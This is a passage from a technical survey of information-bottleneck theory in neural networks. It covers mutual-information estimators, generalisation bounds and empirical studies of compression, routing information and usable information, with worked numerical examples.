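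The table compares its average squared error with that of Kraskov's method. The true values ranged from 0 to 40.

| Samples | MIST, familiar types of distribution | Kraskov | MIST, new types of distribution | Kraskov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100 | 3.1 | 30 | 8.0 | 37 |
| 100–300 | 0.34 | 28 | 7.3 | 35 |
| 300–500 | 0.28 | 27 | 8.8 | 43 |

MIST is far more accurate on types of distribution in its training data than on new ones. On new types it is still more accurate than Kraskov's method, but its average squared error of 8.8 corresponds to a typical error of about 3, and more samples barely reduce it. The errors vary so widely between datasets that a few difficult datasets probably account for most of these averages.

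The simulated datasets act as a prior, much as the assumed range of entropies does in the NSB estimator. With squared error, the best possible prediction is the average true information among simulated datasets that resemble the one being measured. If a layer's activations resemble none of them, that average is little evidence of the layer's information. The new types of distribution in the test came from the same software as the training data, so activations could differ from the training data much more than those types did. The error grew considerably when a distribution was new and also had more dimensions than those in training.

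Gritsai and colleagues also found that MIST's estimates do not reliably satisfy the data processing inequality. On the information plane, the estimates could therefore show information increasing with depth, which the inequality rules out. The tests stop at 32 dimensions, so they provide no evidence about layers with hundreds of units.

### Measuring something else

Instead of mutual information, some researchers calculate a substitute that is easier to estimate in wide layers. One substitute is sliced mutual information, which Ziv Goldfeld and Kristjan Greenewald proposed in 2021. The analyst picks a random direction in the input space and another in the activation space, projects the data onto each, and estimates the mutual information between the two resulting numbers. The analyst then repeats this for many random pairs of directions and takes the mean. Nearest-neighbour methods work well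 for these estimates because each projection is a single number. Like mutual information, the sliced version is zero only when the variables are independent.

Sliced mutual information can also be finite where mutual information is infinite. For example, if X consists of two independent normal variables with variance 1 and T is an exact copy of X, then a projection of X and a projection of T at an angle α to each other have a correlation of cos α. They therefore share −½ log₂(1 − cos² α), or −log₂ |sin α|, bits. The average over all angles is exactly 1 bit.

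Sliced mutual information does not satisfy the data processing inequality, so it can increase from one layer to the next. Suppose X is a single normal variable and T is a layer of 100 independent normal units, all with variance 1. Only one unit is related to X, with a squared correlation of 0.99, so I(X;T) is 3.3 bits. A random direction mixes that unit with 99 irrelevant ones, so the sliced information is only about 0.007 bits. If the next layer keeps the relevant unit and drops the rest, I(X;T) is still 3.3 bits, but the sliced value rises to 3.3. The sliced value depends on how much of a layer's variation relates to the input as well as how much information there is. That may be worth knowing, but a rise or fall in it during training does not mean the same thing as a rise or fall in I(X;T).

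Matrix-based Rényi entropy avoids estimating probabilities altogether. The analyst calculates the similarity of every pair of activation vectors, usually exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² / 2s²), and puts the results in an N × N matrix. Dividing it by N makes its eigenvalues λ add up to 1, as probabilities do. The entropy is then

S = log₂(Σ λᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

where the analyst chooses α, often just above 1, which makes S almost equal to −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ. To get a version of mutual information, one builds a similar matrix for the inputs, multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and rescales the product to obtain a joint entropy, and subtracts this from the sum of the separate entropies.

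The formula depends on the number of units only through the distances, so the calculation is as easy for 10,000 units as for ten. Butakov and his co-authors suggest that such alternative definitions may be less affected by high dimensions. But the entropy equals the kernel density bound when the activation vectors all coincide, form tight clusters of equal size, or are all far apart. Like the bound, it also depends on the assumed width s.

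At intermediate distances, S and the mutual information differ. For two equally likely inputs whose activations are two widths apart, S is 0.99 bits with α close to 1, while the mutual information with Gaussian noise of the same width is only about 0.49 bits. Shannon's theorems connect mutual information to what a decoder can recover, but they don't apply to S, even though it is also measured in bits. S is better understood as a measure of how many separate groups the activations form.

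### Text and language models

The true mutual information between texts can be far larger than any value that can be guaranteed. McAllester and Stratos estimated the information shared by related documents as a difference of entropies, using recurrent neural networks trained on text. The estimates were about 120 bits for two news articles about related events and about 55 bits for an English sentence and its German translation. For randomly matched pairs, they were −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so the method was wrong by at least that much, which is small compared with 120 bits.

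By their own theorem, they would need about 10¹⁷ pairs of articles to guarantee 120 bits for every possible distribution. They had 68,348 pairs for training, enough to guarantee at most 39 bits. The 120-bit estimate therefore depends on how well the networks model text. It is also an estimate for the articles, not for the activations of the networks used to make it.

In a language model, it matters even more which quantity is estimated. The model normally processes text deterministically, so if no two passages produce the same activation vector, I(X;T) equals the entropy of the passages, before and after training. A layer's information about the next word is more useful and much easier to bound. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, it is at most 16.6 bits. If word frequencies alone give an entropy of 10 bits, and a simple predictor trained on the layer has a cross-entropy of 6 bits on new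 text, the layer carries at least about 4 bits about the next word. A matrix-based entropy calculated for the same layer from 1,000 passages could be anything up to 10 bits, depending on the kernel width used to compute similarities.

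## Do networks that compress generalise better?

A network generalizes if it performs well on inputs it has not trained on. Researchers measure this by its accuracy on new examples, or by the generalization gap, which is its average error on new examples minus its average error on the training set. The two measures can rank networks differently. A network that correctly classifies 60% of both training and new images has no gap, while one that correctly classifies 100% of the training images and 90% of the new ones has a gap of ten percentage points but is much more accurate on new images.

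### Why compression should help

Tishby and Zaslavsky argued that the complexity of a layer is about 2^I(X;T), not the number of activation vectors it could produce. The argument has three steps:

1. The input has about 2^H(X) typical values, and about 2^H(X|T) of them share each value of T. The layer therefore sorts the inputs into about 2^I(X;T) groups.
2. The later layers cannot separate inputs within a group. With two labels, they can therefore label the groups in 2 to the power 2^I(X;T) ways.
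3. The number of examples needed to choose reliably among a set of functions grows with the logarithm of the number of functions, which here is about 2^I(X;T).

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, write the resulting conjecture as

gap ≤ √[ (2^I(X;T) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ]

Here n is the number of training examples, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Suppose a layer keeps 10 bits about the input, which means 1,024 groups, and we want a gap of at most 0.1 with 95% probability. The formula gives (1,024 + 3.7) / 0.02, or about 51,400 examples. Keeping 9 bits means 512 groups, which roughly halves the number of examples needed, to about 25,800.

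In the 12-bit task, with 85% of the patterns in the training set, the bound is 0.77 if the layer keeps all 12 bits, which is useless because random guessing has an error rate of only 0.5. If the layer keeps 6 bits, enough to identify each pattern's family, the bound is 0.10. If layers lost this much information and the formula were correct, compression would explain much of why networks generalise.

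### Where the argument breaks down

The first step treats entropy as a count of possible inputs, but entropy is an average, and there can be far more rare inputs than it suggests. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) constructs inputs of this kind. For example, one input value might occur 90% of the time while 40,600 others share the remaining 10% equally. The entropy is only 2 bits, so the argument gives four groups and a requirement of about 6,200 examples for a gap of 0.025. But if the labels follow no pattern, a learner has to see half of the rare values to get its error that low, which takes about 280,000 examples.

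Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues proved a correct version for features that do not depend on the training data. It requires about 2^(6H/ε) / ε² examples, where H is the entropy of the features and ε is the acceptable gap. If H is 10 bits and ε is 0.1, the factor 2^(6H/ε) is 2⁶⁰⁰. They also showed that the ε in the exponent is unavoidable without further assumptions. Some distributions with 2 bits of entropy need as many as 2¹⁰⁰ examples for an error of 1%.

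The argument also assumes that the encoder, the part of the network that turns X into T, was fixed before anyone drew the training examples. In deep learning, the encoder learns from those same examples. Suppose an encoder memorises 50,000 images with two equally common labels. It outputs the stored label for each of them and 0 for every other image. T has only two values, so I(X;T) is at most 1 bit, and the formula guarantees a gap below 0.01. The real gap is 0.5, because the network is perfect on the training set and right only half the time on new images. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that the encoder depends on the training data. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues conclude that low entropy alone can't guarantee generalisation when the features are learned.

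Finally, the bound is infinite when I(X;T) is infinite, as it usually is in a deterministic network with continuous inputs. Treating the n training examples as the only inputs doesn't help, because if they all have different activations, then 2^I(X;T) = n and the bound is about 0.71 both before and after training.

### A bound that includes the encoder

Kawaguchi and colleagues set out to prove a bound that holds for learned encoders. Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and smaller terms, it is

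gap ≲ √[ (I(X;T|Y) + I(E;S)) / n ]

I(X;T|Y) is the information a layer has about the input beyond what the label gives. A layer that encodes only which of ten equally common classes is correct has an I(X;T) of 3.3 bits but an I(X;T|Y) of zero. I(X;T|Y) is a better measure of unneeded information than I(X;T), because I(X;T) can't be zero in a useful layer.

I(E;S) is the information that the learned encoder E gives about the training set S. It would be large for the memorizing encoder, which reveals many of the images it trained on, so the bound no longer guarantees a small gap. Including more layers in the encoder tends to lower I(X;T|Y) and raise I(E;S). The theorem uses whichever layer gives the smallest bound.

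The required number of examples now grows roughly in proportion to the information instead of exponentially, so going from 10 bits to 9 reduces it by about a tenth instead of half. The omitted constants can also be very large, and they must be for inputs like those of Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues, which no algorithm can learn from a reasonable number of examples.

The proof assumes a bounded loss and finitely many possible inputs and encoders, as on a digital computer. The information is then finite, but I(X;T|Y) is still the same for any tanh network that gives every image different activations, however well the network has learned.

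Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore extend the bound to binned activations. The bound then contains the binned information plus 2C, where C is the most that binning can change the loss. Wider bins lower the information but raise C, so an analyst can't keep improving the bound by widening the bins. The original choice of 30 bins lacked this sort of justification. The theorem supports only one direction of the theory, since a network can have a small generalization gap even when the bound is large. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling this information as one way to control generalization error, but not a necessary one.

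### Do these quantities predict the gap?

In their largest experiment, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 540 ResNets on the CIFAR-10 photographs, varying the architecture, weight decay (which shrinks the weights during training), batch size, training sample and random seed. The table gives the correlation of several quantities with the gap in loss. A positive value means that networks with more information tended to have larger gaps. The linear correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while the rank correlation compares only how the networks rank on the two quantities.

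| Estimated quantity | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;T), average over layers | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| I(X;T), smallest value in any layer | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Information in all the weights about the training set | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| I(X;T\|Y) plus encoder information, smallest value in any layer | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The same sum, with several starting weights | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Adding the encoder term clearly helps when the linear measure is used, but the average I(X;T) alone does almost as well when judged by rank. These networks were deterministic, so the researchers added noise to the activations for the analysis. They chose the noise level by a statistical fit that also required the estimates to decrease from layer to layer. The adaptive noise used by Chelombiev and colleagues gave weaker results.

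Kawaguchi and colleagues came closer to an intervention by training 216 small networks with noisy features on a five-class problem while holding one estimate of I(X;T) at about half its usual value. Although this estimate was nearly constant, the generalization gap still varied. The gap had a correlation of 0.37 with a second estimate of I(X;T) and 0.41 with the best combination of I(X;T) and encoder information, so the encoder term explained little of the remaining difference.

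### Reformulations from 2025 and 2026

In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) replace I(X;T) with a quantity based on synergy, the information that several inputs give only in combination. For example, if a label is 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1, neither bit alone gives any information about the label, but together they determine it. To compute their complexity term, they measure how much information each input feature gives about a variable Q, and how much all the other features give without it, then average the results. Q is built from the network's outputs and the labels. The complexity term fell during training for all five activation functions they tried, including ReLU, while I(X;T) fell only for tanh.

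However, a fall in this term doesn't mean that a hidden layer has lost information about its input. The theorem connecting it to the original theory assumes perfect training accuracy, so Q equals the label. The term then depends only on the data and is the same for a network that generalises and one that has memorised the training set. The term is also hard to estimate. For ResNets, Westphal and colleagues reduced each image to 50 numbers and binned them. Even two bins for each of 49 numbers give 2⁴⁹ possible patterns, so almost every image probably had a unique pattern. The estimate would then be close to the entropy of Q whatever the features contributed.

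Their evidence on generalisation comes from ResNets of 20 to 110 layers, in which a different measure of synergy had a correlation of −0.79 with the generalisation gap. Networks with more synergy tended to have a smaller gap, but depth could have affected both.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, measure the compression of weights instead of activations. They show that the encoder term cannot exceed the average number of bits needed to describe the weights. To estimate this number, they train a network on a growing part of the dataset, add up its loss on the next block of examples at each stage, and subtract the final network's loss on the whole training set. They call the result the "prequential regret". Its linear correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.92 across 540 CIFAR-10 networks and also above 0.9 across 99 CIFAR-100 networks.

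The regret predicts the generalisation gap largely because it measures similar gaps on smaller training sets. Each block contains examples that the network has not yet trained on, so the regret is a sum of errors on new data minus an error on training data.

The link between regret and description length also requires a condition that nobody can check directly. Yang and colleagues say it fails when a network memorizes strongly or underfits, meaning it has not learned even the training set well.

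More seriously, the printed formula for their generalization guarantee permits a test error of 100%, however small the regret is. The description of a model must include which examples formed the training set, and that alone is enough to specify a labeling that is right on every training example and wrong on every test example. The formula would exclude this labeling only if its description had a probability above 1/C, where C is the number of ways to choose the training set, but the formula always uses a smaller probability.

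In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to language models. They scale each activation vector to length 1 and assign it partly to each of many random reference points, a softer form of binning. In most of their analysis, X is the current token (a word or part of a word) and Y is the next one. As the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model trained, its information about X rose and then fell. The 1-billion-parameter version did not compress in the same way. Across 47 finished models, those with less information about the current token tended to score higher on six benchmarks (r = −0.38). The ratio of I(T;Y) to I(X;T) was a better predictor of scores (r = 0.52).

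A lower I(X;T) here means the activations contain less information about the current token, not about the whole passage. A model could compress in this sense by using more of its capacity for context, and Conklin and colleagues found proportionally more information about context in better models. Benchmark scores also don't measure the generalisation gap, and the models differed in their training data and methods.

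### 375 networks with binary activations

Nothnagel and Geiger tested whether compressed layers are associated with better accuracy, using networks where I(X;T) can be computed without binning or assuming noise. Each unit in the fully connected hidden layers outputs 1 if its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so I(X;T) is the entropy of a layer's binary patterns. They trained 125 configurations three times each, for 3,000 epochs, on the 12-bit task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10.

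A layer of d units has k = 2ᵈ possible patterns, and Nothnagel and Geiger's strict criterion requires the number of samples to grow at least as fast as k²/(log k)². This allows at most seven units with the 12-bit task's roughly 800 validation examples, and ten with the 10,000 test images in each of the other datasets. By Miller's formula, the remaining bias is at most about 0.11 bits in the first case and 0.07 bits in the second, so the rule seems reasonable. They also report two wider layers from the 12-bit task and mark them as unreliable. They could have measured those layers exactly by using all 4,096 inputs.

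They define a compression factor as

(highest I(X;T) − average I(X;T) over the last 50 epochs) / highest I(X;T)

A layer that peaks at 8 bits and finishes at 6 has a compression factor of 25%. Every group of experiments showed some compression, and the large majority of experiments had a factor of at least 25%. In one MNIST network, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 bits, which suggests that its activation patterns had mostly collapsed to one per class.

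But this is weak evidence for a separate compression phase. The factor cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever the final average is below the peak. In the plotted examples, the peak came in the first epoch, so I(X;T) had no fitting phase. Random weights produce varied binary patterns from the start, whereas the small initial activations of an ordinary network fall into only a few bins. In a CIFAR-10 network that reached only 53% accuracy, most of the compression came before the information about the label began to rise.

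### Why the correlations change sign

For each architecture, Nothnagel and Geiger calculated the rank correlation between I(X;T) and accuracy on new examples at the end of training. A negative correlation means that greater compression went with higher accuracy, as the theory predicts, and a positive one means the opposite.

| Network | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide first layer, then 20–20–20–10 | −0.76 | −0.36 | – |
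| LeNet5, a small convolutional network | −0.57 | −0.29* | −0.64 |
| LeNet5 with narrower later layers | – | – | −0.26* |
| LeNet5 with later layers of varying width | – | – | 0.49 |
| Small network, last hidden layer | 0.38 | 0.77 | – |
| Small network, layer before it | −0.08* | 0.57 | – |
| Bottleneck of 2 to 10 units before the last hidden layer | 0.68 | 0.86 | – |
| Bottleneck of 2 to 10 units, then wider layers | 0.78 | 0.60 | – |

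An asterisk marks a value that is not statistically significant at the 5% level. In the 12-bit task, the four layers have correlations between 0.50 and 0.60. Of the nineteen correlations, twelve are positive and seven are negative.

Nothnagel and Geiger's main explanation is that a layer can lose information either by discarding details that don't matter for the label or by underfitting and discarding what the network needs. They varied weight decay from none to very strong. In the small FashionMNIST network, I(X;T) and accuracy both rose at first, then fell once weight decay passed a certain level, which gives a positive correlation. If accuracy rises and then falls while I(X;T) moves steadily in one direction, the correlation's sign depends on which weight-decay values the researcher includes.

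The architecture of the bottleneck networks helps to explain the positive values. A two-unit bottleneck can produce only four patterns, so the layers after it can carry at most 2 bits and the network can predict at most four of the ten classes, which keeps both information and accuracy low.

Underfitting doesn't explain every result. In the MNIST network with the wide first layer, stronger weight decay raised I(X;T) and lowered accuracy, which produced the correlation of −0.76. Nothnagel and Geiger call it surprising that stronger regularization can increase the information, and they leave the explanation to future work.

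These results do not necessarily contradict those of Kawaguchi and colleagues, who compared information with the generalisation gap instead of accuracy. A badly underfitted network has little information, low accuracy and a small gap. Within the same set of networks, less information could therefore go with both smaller gaps and worse predictions.

The study covers only the narrowest layers of small networks. The results are enough to reject a general rule that lower I(X;T) means better accuracy, but they don't show what would happen if one lowered I(X;T) and changed nothing else.

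### What a causal test would need

*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) argues that the mixed evidence, including networks that generalise without measurable compression and others that compress while overfitting, undermines the information bottleneck as a causal explanation. But compression could correlate positively with generalisation in some experiments and negatively in others even if discarding irrelevant details helps, because underfitting could hide the benefit. Varying weight decay can't settle whether compression helps, because weight decay may affect accuracy independently of I(X;T).

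A causal test would have to set I(X;T|Y) directly. Researchers could take networks with the same architecture and the same built-in noise, randomly assign them different levels of I(X;T|Y), and keep I(T;Y) and the training loss as equal as possible. If networks with lower levels then made smaller errors on new examples, underfitting could not be the reason. The noise has to be part of the network because rescaling the weights of a deterministic network can change its measured information without changing its predictions.

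A penalty that forces a layer to discard information also changes the layer's weights, and it could improve generalization by making the encoder simpler. The test would therefore need a comparison group with an equally strong penalty on the weights that leaves I(X;T|Y) unchanged, and a usable estimate of I(E;S). Kawaguchi and colleagues' experiment with constrained networks had part of this design, but it held I(X;T) at a single level, so it could not show the effect of changing that level.

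## How much of a measured value comes from the network and how much from the analyst?

A causal test of compression needs a measure that changes only when the network does. Most reported values also depend on the analyst's choices, and nobody can split them into a network's share and an analyst's share. In the earlier example of a linear unit, the information depends only on the ratio of the network's weight to the noise the analyst adds. Starting from 3.3 bits, doubling the weight adds about 1 bit, and so does halving the noise.

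It does make sense to ask how far the value moves when one ingredient changes and the others stay the same.

| Ingredient | Who fixes it | How to test its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activation function | The designer and the training run | Compare with random weights, with shuffled training labels and with other runs |
| Input distribution | The analyst, usually by choosing a dataset | Change the probabilities of the inputs, or use another dataset |
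| Choice of variables | The analyst | Measure single units as well as the layer, and the label as well as the input |
| Bin width or noise | The analyst, unless the network itself rounds or adds noise | Repeat over a wide range, and rescale or rotate the activations |
| Estimator | The analyst | Apply several to the same target, and to data with a known answer |
| Sample size | The analyst, within the limits of the data | Repeat on halves and quarters, and count the patterns that occur only once |

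The weights, inputs, variables and resolution define the quantity being measured. The estimator and sample size should affect only the error in the estimate. But an estimator that uses binning also sets the resolution, and adding examples changes the quantity itself if the analyst treats the examples as the only possible inputs.

Rotating all of a layer's activation vectors together is a useful test of binning. It changes neither the exact information nor the information with Gaussian noise of equal strength in every unit, but it moves activations across the edges of bins drawn unit by unit. Any change in the binned value therefore comes from the bins.

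### Letting the network set the resolution

One remedy is to take the resolution, the most arbitrary of these choices, from the network. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* groups inputs by which units they switch on, in the chosen layer and every layer before it. Each group is called a linear region, because within it the network computes a single linear function plus a constant. For example, the two units ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) divide the possible values of x into three regions: below 0, between 0 and 1, and above 1. The network's weights and biases determine these boundaries. Multiplying a unit's weights and bias by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten to keep the network's output the same, can change a binned value but doesn't move the boundaries.

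Let Π be the region that an input falls into. One can write the information that Π and T together give about the label in two ways, by starting with Π and adding T, or by starting with T and adding Π. Setting the two equal gives

I(T;Y) = I(Y;Π) + I(Y;T|Π) − I(Y;Π|T)

The researchers call I(Y;Π) the routing information. I(Y;T|Π) is the information about the label that the exact activations add once the region is known. I(Y;Π|T), the routing loss, is the information about the label that the region adds once the activations are known.

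The four equally likely inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 show how the terms work:

| Activation T | Label Y | Routing information | Added within regions | Routing loss | I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | negative or positive | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| ReLU(x) | odd or even | 0 | 0.5 bits | 0 | 0.5 bits |
| Absolute value of x | negative or positive | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

A network can compute the absolute value of x by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) in its second layer. The region still identifies which first-layer unit was on, and therefore the sign of x, but the second layer's activation doesn't. Later layers receive only that activation, so they can't recover the sign, even though the routing information is a full bit.

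Routing information also can't fall with depth, because each new layer divides the existing regions further and never merges them. The researchers found that it rose from layer to layer on all three of their datasets, but a measure that can't fall is unsuited to testing whether deeper layers discard information.

### Agreement and saturation

The researchers compared their estimate with three others on 75 small networks. The data were artificial points in a plane, divided into seven classes, measurements of cells from breast tumors, and MNIST digits reduced to ten numbers each. Across all the networks, their estimate had a correlation of 0.91 with binning, 0.92 with a clustering method and 0.89 with a nearest-neighbor estimator.

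These figures overstate the agreement because they pool datasets whose label entropies range from 0.95 to 3.32 bits. Among the 15 MNIST networks alone, the correlations were between 0.69 and 0.76. They also depended on the settings of the other methods. With 30 bins per unit on MNIST, the correlation was 0.82 before the Miller–Madow correction and −0.89 after it. The researchers present the comparison as a consistency check, not as evidence that routing information approximates I(T;Y).

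Although the network sets the boundaries of the regions, the estimate also depends on how the samples are spread across them. If every occupied region holds exactly one sample, the plug-in estimate equals the entropy of the labels, whatever the network has learned. To detect this, the researchers divide the number of occupied regions by the number of samples. On the ten-number version of MNIST, with 10,000 test images, this ratio was 0.12 for networks with three layers of 7 units, 0.95 for layers of 25 and 0.998 for layers of 50. Networks of ordinary width are far too wide for the method to work.

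Standard corrections didn't help. When the ratio was above 0.9, the Miller–Madow correction gave an average of −2.5 bits, but mutual information can't be negative. Three other corrections left the estimate within 0.07 bits of its maximum. Repeating the training with new starting weights didn't reveal the bias either, because the estimates varied least where they were most biased.

The researchers propose merging regions in which the network computes the same linear function to within a tolerance, ε, between 0 and 2. With 10 or more input numbers and ε = 0.5, merging lowered the estimate for layers of 15 units to between 0.27 and 0.43 bits below the maximum, but the estimate for layers of 50 units stayed within 0.004 bits of the maximum. Changing ε from 0.3 to 0.5, both within the recommended range, moved the estimate by up to 0.30 bits. The analyst is therefore again choosing a resolution,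 but ε is easier to report and check than a set of bins because it is a single number that doesn't depend on the scale of the weights.

### High values without learning

An estimate can also be high for a network that has learned nothing useful. The researchers shuffled the training labels of the seven-class points, trained networks on them, and measured the routing information about the true labels of new points. The maximum was 2.64 bits.

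| Units in each of three layers | Training labels | Accuracy on true labels | Routing information | After merging, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | true | 97.9% | 1.95 bits | 1.83 bits |
| 5 | shuffled | 19.6% | 1.41 bits | 1.10 bits |
| 25 | true | 99.5% | 2.54 bits | 2.36 bits |
| 25 | shuffled | 15.9% | 2.43 bits | 2.33 bits |

The wide network with shuffled labels kept 2.43 bits about the true classes while classifying only 15.9% of the points correctly. The points of each class lie close together in the plane, so almost any fine division of it separates the classes. In the same way, if you lay a fine grid over a map, you can tell which country a point is in from its cell, even if the grid was drawn without regard to borders. Saturation is not the main reason for the high value, since the network had only about one occupied region for every four points.

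The information is real, because someone with a table of the classes found in each region could predict most of the labels. But that information comes from the data and the number of regions. Training on the true labels instead of shuffled ones added 0.54 bits in the narrow network and only 0.10 bits in the wide one.

In a famous example of the same kind of error, neuroscientists in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the large number of statistical tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for the language model BERT with random weights. A simple classifier could predict from its activations, with some success, whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

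The paper recommends running the same analysis on a trained network and on a copy with random weights. It also distinguishes estimation errors from measuring a different quantity than the one the claim is about. Citing the 2.43 bits as evidence that the network learned the classes would be the second kind of mistake. More samples would not fix it, but a control can reveal it.

Random weights and shuffled labels test different explanations. Random weights show what the architecture does before any training. Shuffled labels keep the training, including any growth in the weights, but remove the relationship the network was supposed to learn. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which covers networks that analyze brain recordings, adds that a high score can also come from the capacity of the decoder that reads the activations, or from a weak method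 of comparison.

### Usable information

Another approach accepts that somebody has to read the activations, and states who. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of decoders, such as all linear classifiers. For a layer T and a label Y, it is

I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

A decoder's loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label. H_V(Y|T) is the lowest loss that any decoder in the family V can achieve with the activations, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without them. Usable information is the difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T). It is never negative, because every family must include decoders that ignore the activations. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

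Suppose a unit's activation is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the label is "outer" for ±3 and "inner" for ±1. The activation determines the label, so I(T;Y) is 1 bit. A linear classifier can only make "outer" steadily more or less likely as the activation rises, which helps on one side of zero and hurts equally on the other. It can do no better than guessing, so the usable information is zero. If the next layer computes ReLU(T) and ReLU(−T), their sum is 3 for "outer" and 1 for "inner". A linear classifier can now separate the two labels, so the usable information rises to 1 bit.

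The mutual information is 1 bit in both layers, so it still satisfies the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing has created no new information about the label and has only made the existing information easier to use. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains as much information about the sender's plans as the decrypted text, but a reader who cannot break the code gets almost nothing from it.

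The amount of label information that a simple decoder can use fits what people expect of a deep network better than mutual information does. The pixels of a photograph already contain everything that any later layer could reveal about the label, but the later layers are still useful. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured a rise in label information during training. The exact mutual information could not have risen, but the amount that a simple decoder can use can rise as the network trains.

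Researchers have long trained small classifiers, called probes, on a network's activations, and usable information defines precisely what these probes measure. The label's entropy minus a probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on I(T;Y) and a direct estimate of the usable information for the chosen family of probes. *Conditional probing* (2021) extends the idea to the usable information a layer offers beyond a baseline that the decoder already has.

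Rescaling or rotating the activations doesn't change the value measured with a linear decoder, because the decoder can adjust its weights to compensate. This holds only if the weights can be as large as necessary. Xu and colleagues limit the weights to prove that estimates from samples are reliable. For linear predictions of a continuous variable, with input and output vectors no longer than 1, their formula guarantees an error below about 0.5 bits from 10,000 samples, with 95% probability. This bound is weak, because the quantity itself can't exceed 0.72 bits in this setting, but it falls to 0.05 bits with a million samples. The bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

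The analyst still has to choose a family of classifiers, and a larger family may extract more information. The advantage over binning is that this choice specifies how the information is extracted. Others can test and use the claim that a linear classifier can extract 1 bit, whereas using 30 bins per unit doesn't correspond to any particular way of reading the activations.

### Rebuilding a layer's input

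Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, applied a measure of this kind to nine networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They measured how much of a layer's input a decoder could rebuild from the layer's output. A convolutional layer reads one small patch of its input at a time, so they took one patch from each of 48,000 images and fitted a linear decoder on 40,000 of them. Recoverability is the share of the variance in the remaining 8,000 patches that the decoder reproduces. Xu and colleagues had shown that this share, apart from a factor for the total variance, is the usable information for linear decoders with Gaussian errors.

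In seven of the nine networks, recoverability fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position. The shape of the layers and the variety of their inputs account for much of this apparent compression with depth. Four layers of ResNet50 had the same numbers of inputs and outputs, yet their recoverability was 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The patches entering the layer with 0.85 varied in about half as many directions as those entering the other three, so that layer had less variation to fit into the same number of outputs.

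To see what training contributed, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random ones, in the nine networks and in four more trained on the smaller CIFAR photographs. Averaged over layers, the trained weights recovered less than random weights in 10 of the 13 networks, but the differences were modest, from −0.10 to +0.04. Larger effects in opposite directions can cancel in these averages. In SqueezeNet, one type of layer gained 0.17 from training and another lost 0.13.

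They also copied properties of the trained weights to the random weights, one at a time. Copying the directions to which the trained layer responds raised recoverability in 11 of 13 networks. Copying how strongly the layer responds in each direction lowered recoverability in all 13, as did copying how often its units are active. Training can therefore change a layer in several ways whose effects on recoverability nearly cancel.

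The control isolates the effect of one layer's weights rather than of training as a whole, because the patches still come from trained earlier layers. In VGG16, another of the networks, average recoverability was 0.124 lower after training on 100 classes of photographs than after training on 10. With random weights in the layer under test, the gap was still 0.123, so almost all of it came from the inputs that the earlier layers supplied.

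The choice of decoder also affected the measured value. Before their main test of decoder size, Spiridonov and colleagues set two standards for the stability of the results, and the decoders met neither. In layers with a real bottleneck, larger decoders kept recovering more information. However, the direction of the difference between trained and random weights stayed the same in 18 of 20 cases.

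Two layers can also rank in opposite orders by recoverability and by mutual information. Suppose an input varies in ten independent directions, one with a variance of 100 and nine with a variance of 1. One layer passes on only the large direction, and another passes on only the nine small ones, both with a noise variance of 0.01.

| Directions kept | Mutual information | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|
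| One large | 6.6 bits | 92% |
| Nine small | 30 bits | 8% |

Mutual information counts every direction that stands out from the noise, while recoverability gives more weight to directions with more variance, so the two measures can rank the same filters differently. Spiridonov and colleagues tested this in a Gaussian model of patches from ResNet18, for which they could calculate the information exactly. The two measures ranked trained and random filters in opposite orders in 6 of 16 comparisons. A finding that a layer "keeps less of its input" may therefore depend on which measure the researcher means, even with no sampling error.

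### Do the bits describe what a layer represents?

Some philosophers explain what a mental state is about, its content, by the information it carries. Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) defines a signal's content as the condition at its source on which the signal lawfully depends, and calls information in this sense "perfectly objective". On this view, an activation of 0 in the ReLU example carries the information that the input was −2 or −1. A tanh unit gives every input a different activation, so each activation would carry the information that one specific input arrived. After binning, it carries only the information that the input belonged to a certain group, and wider bins make larger groups. The bin width therefore changes the content as well as the number of bits.

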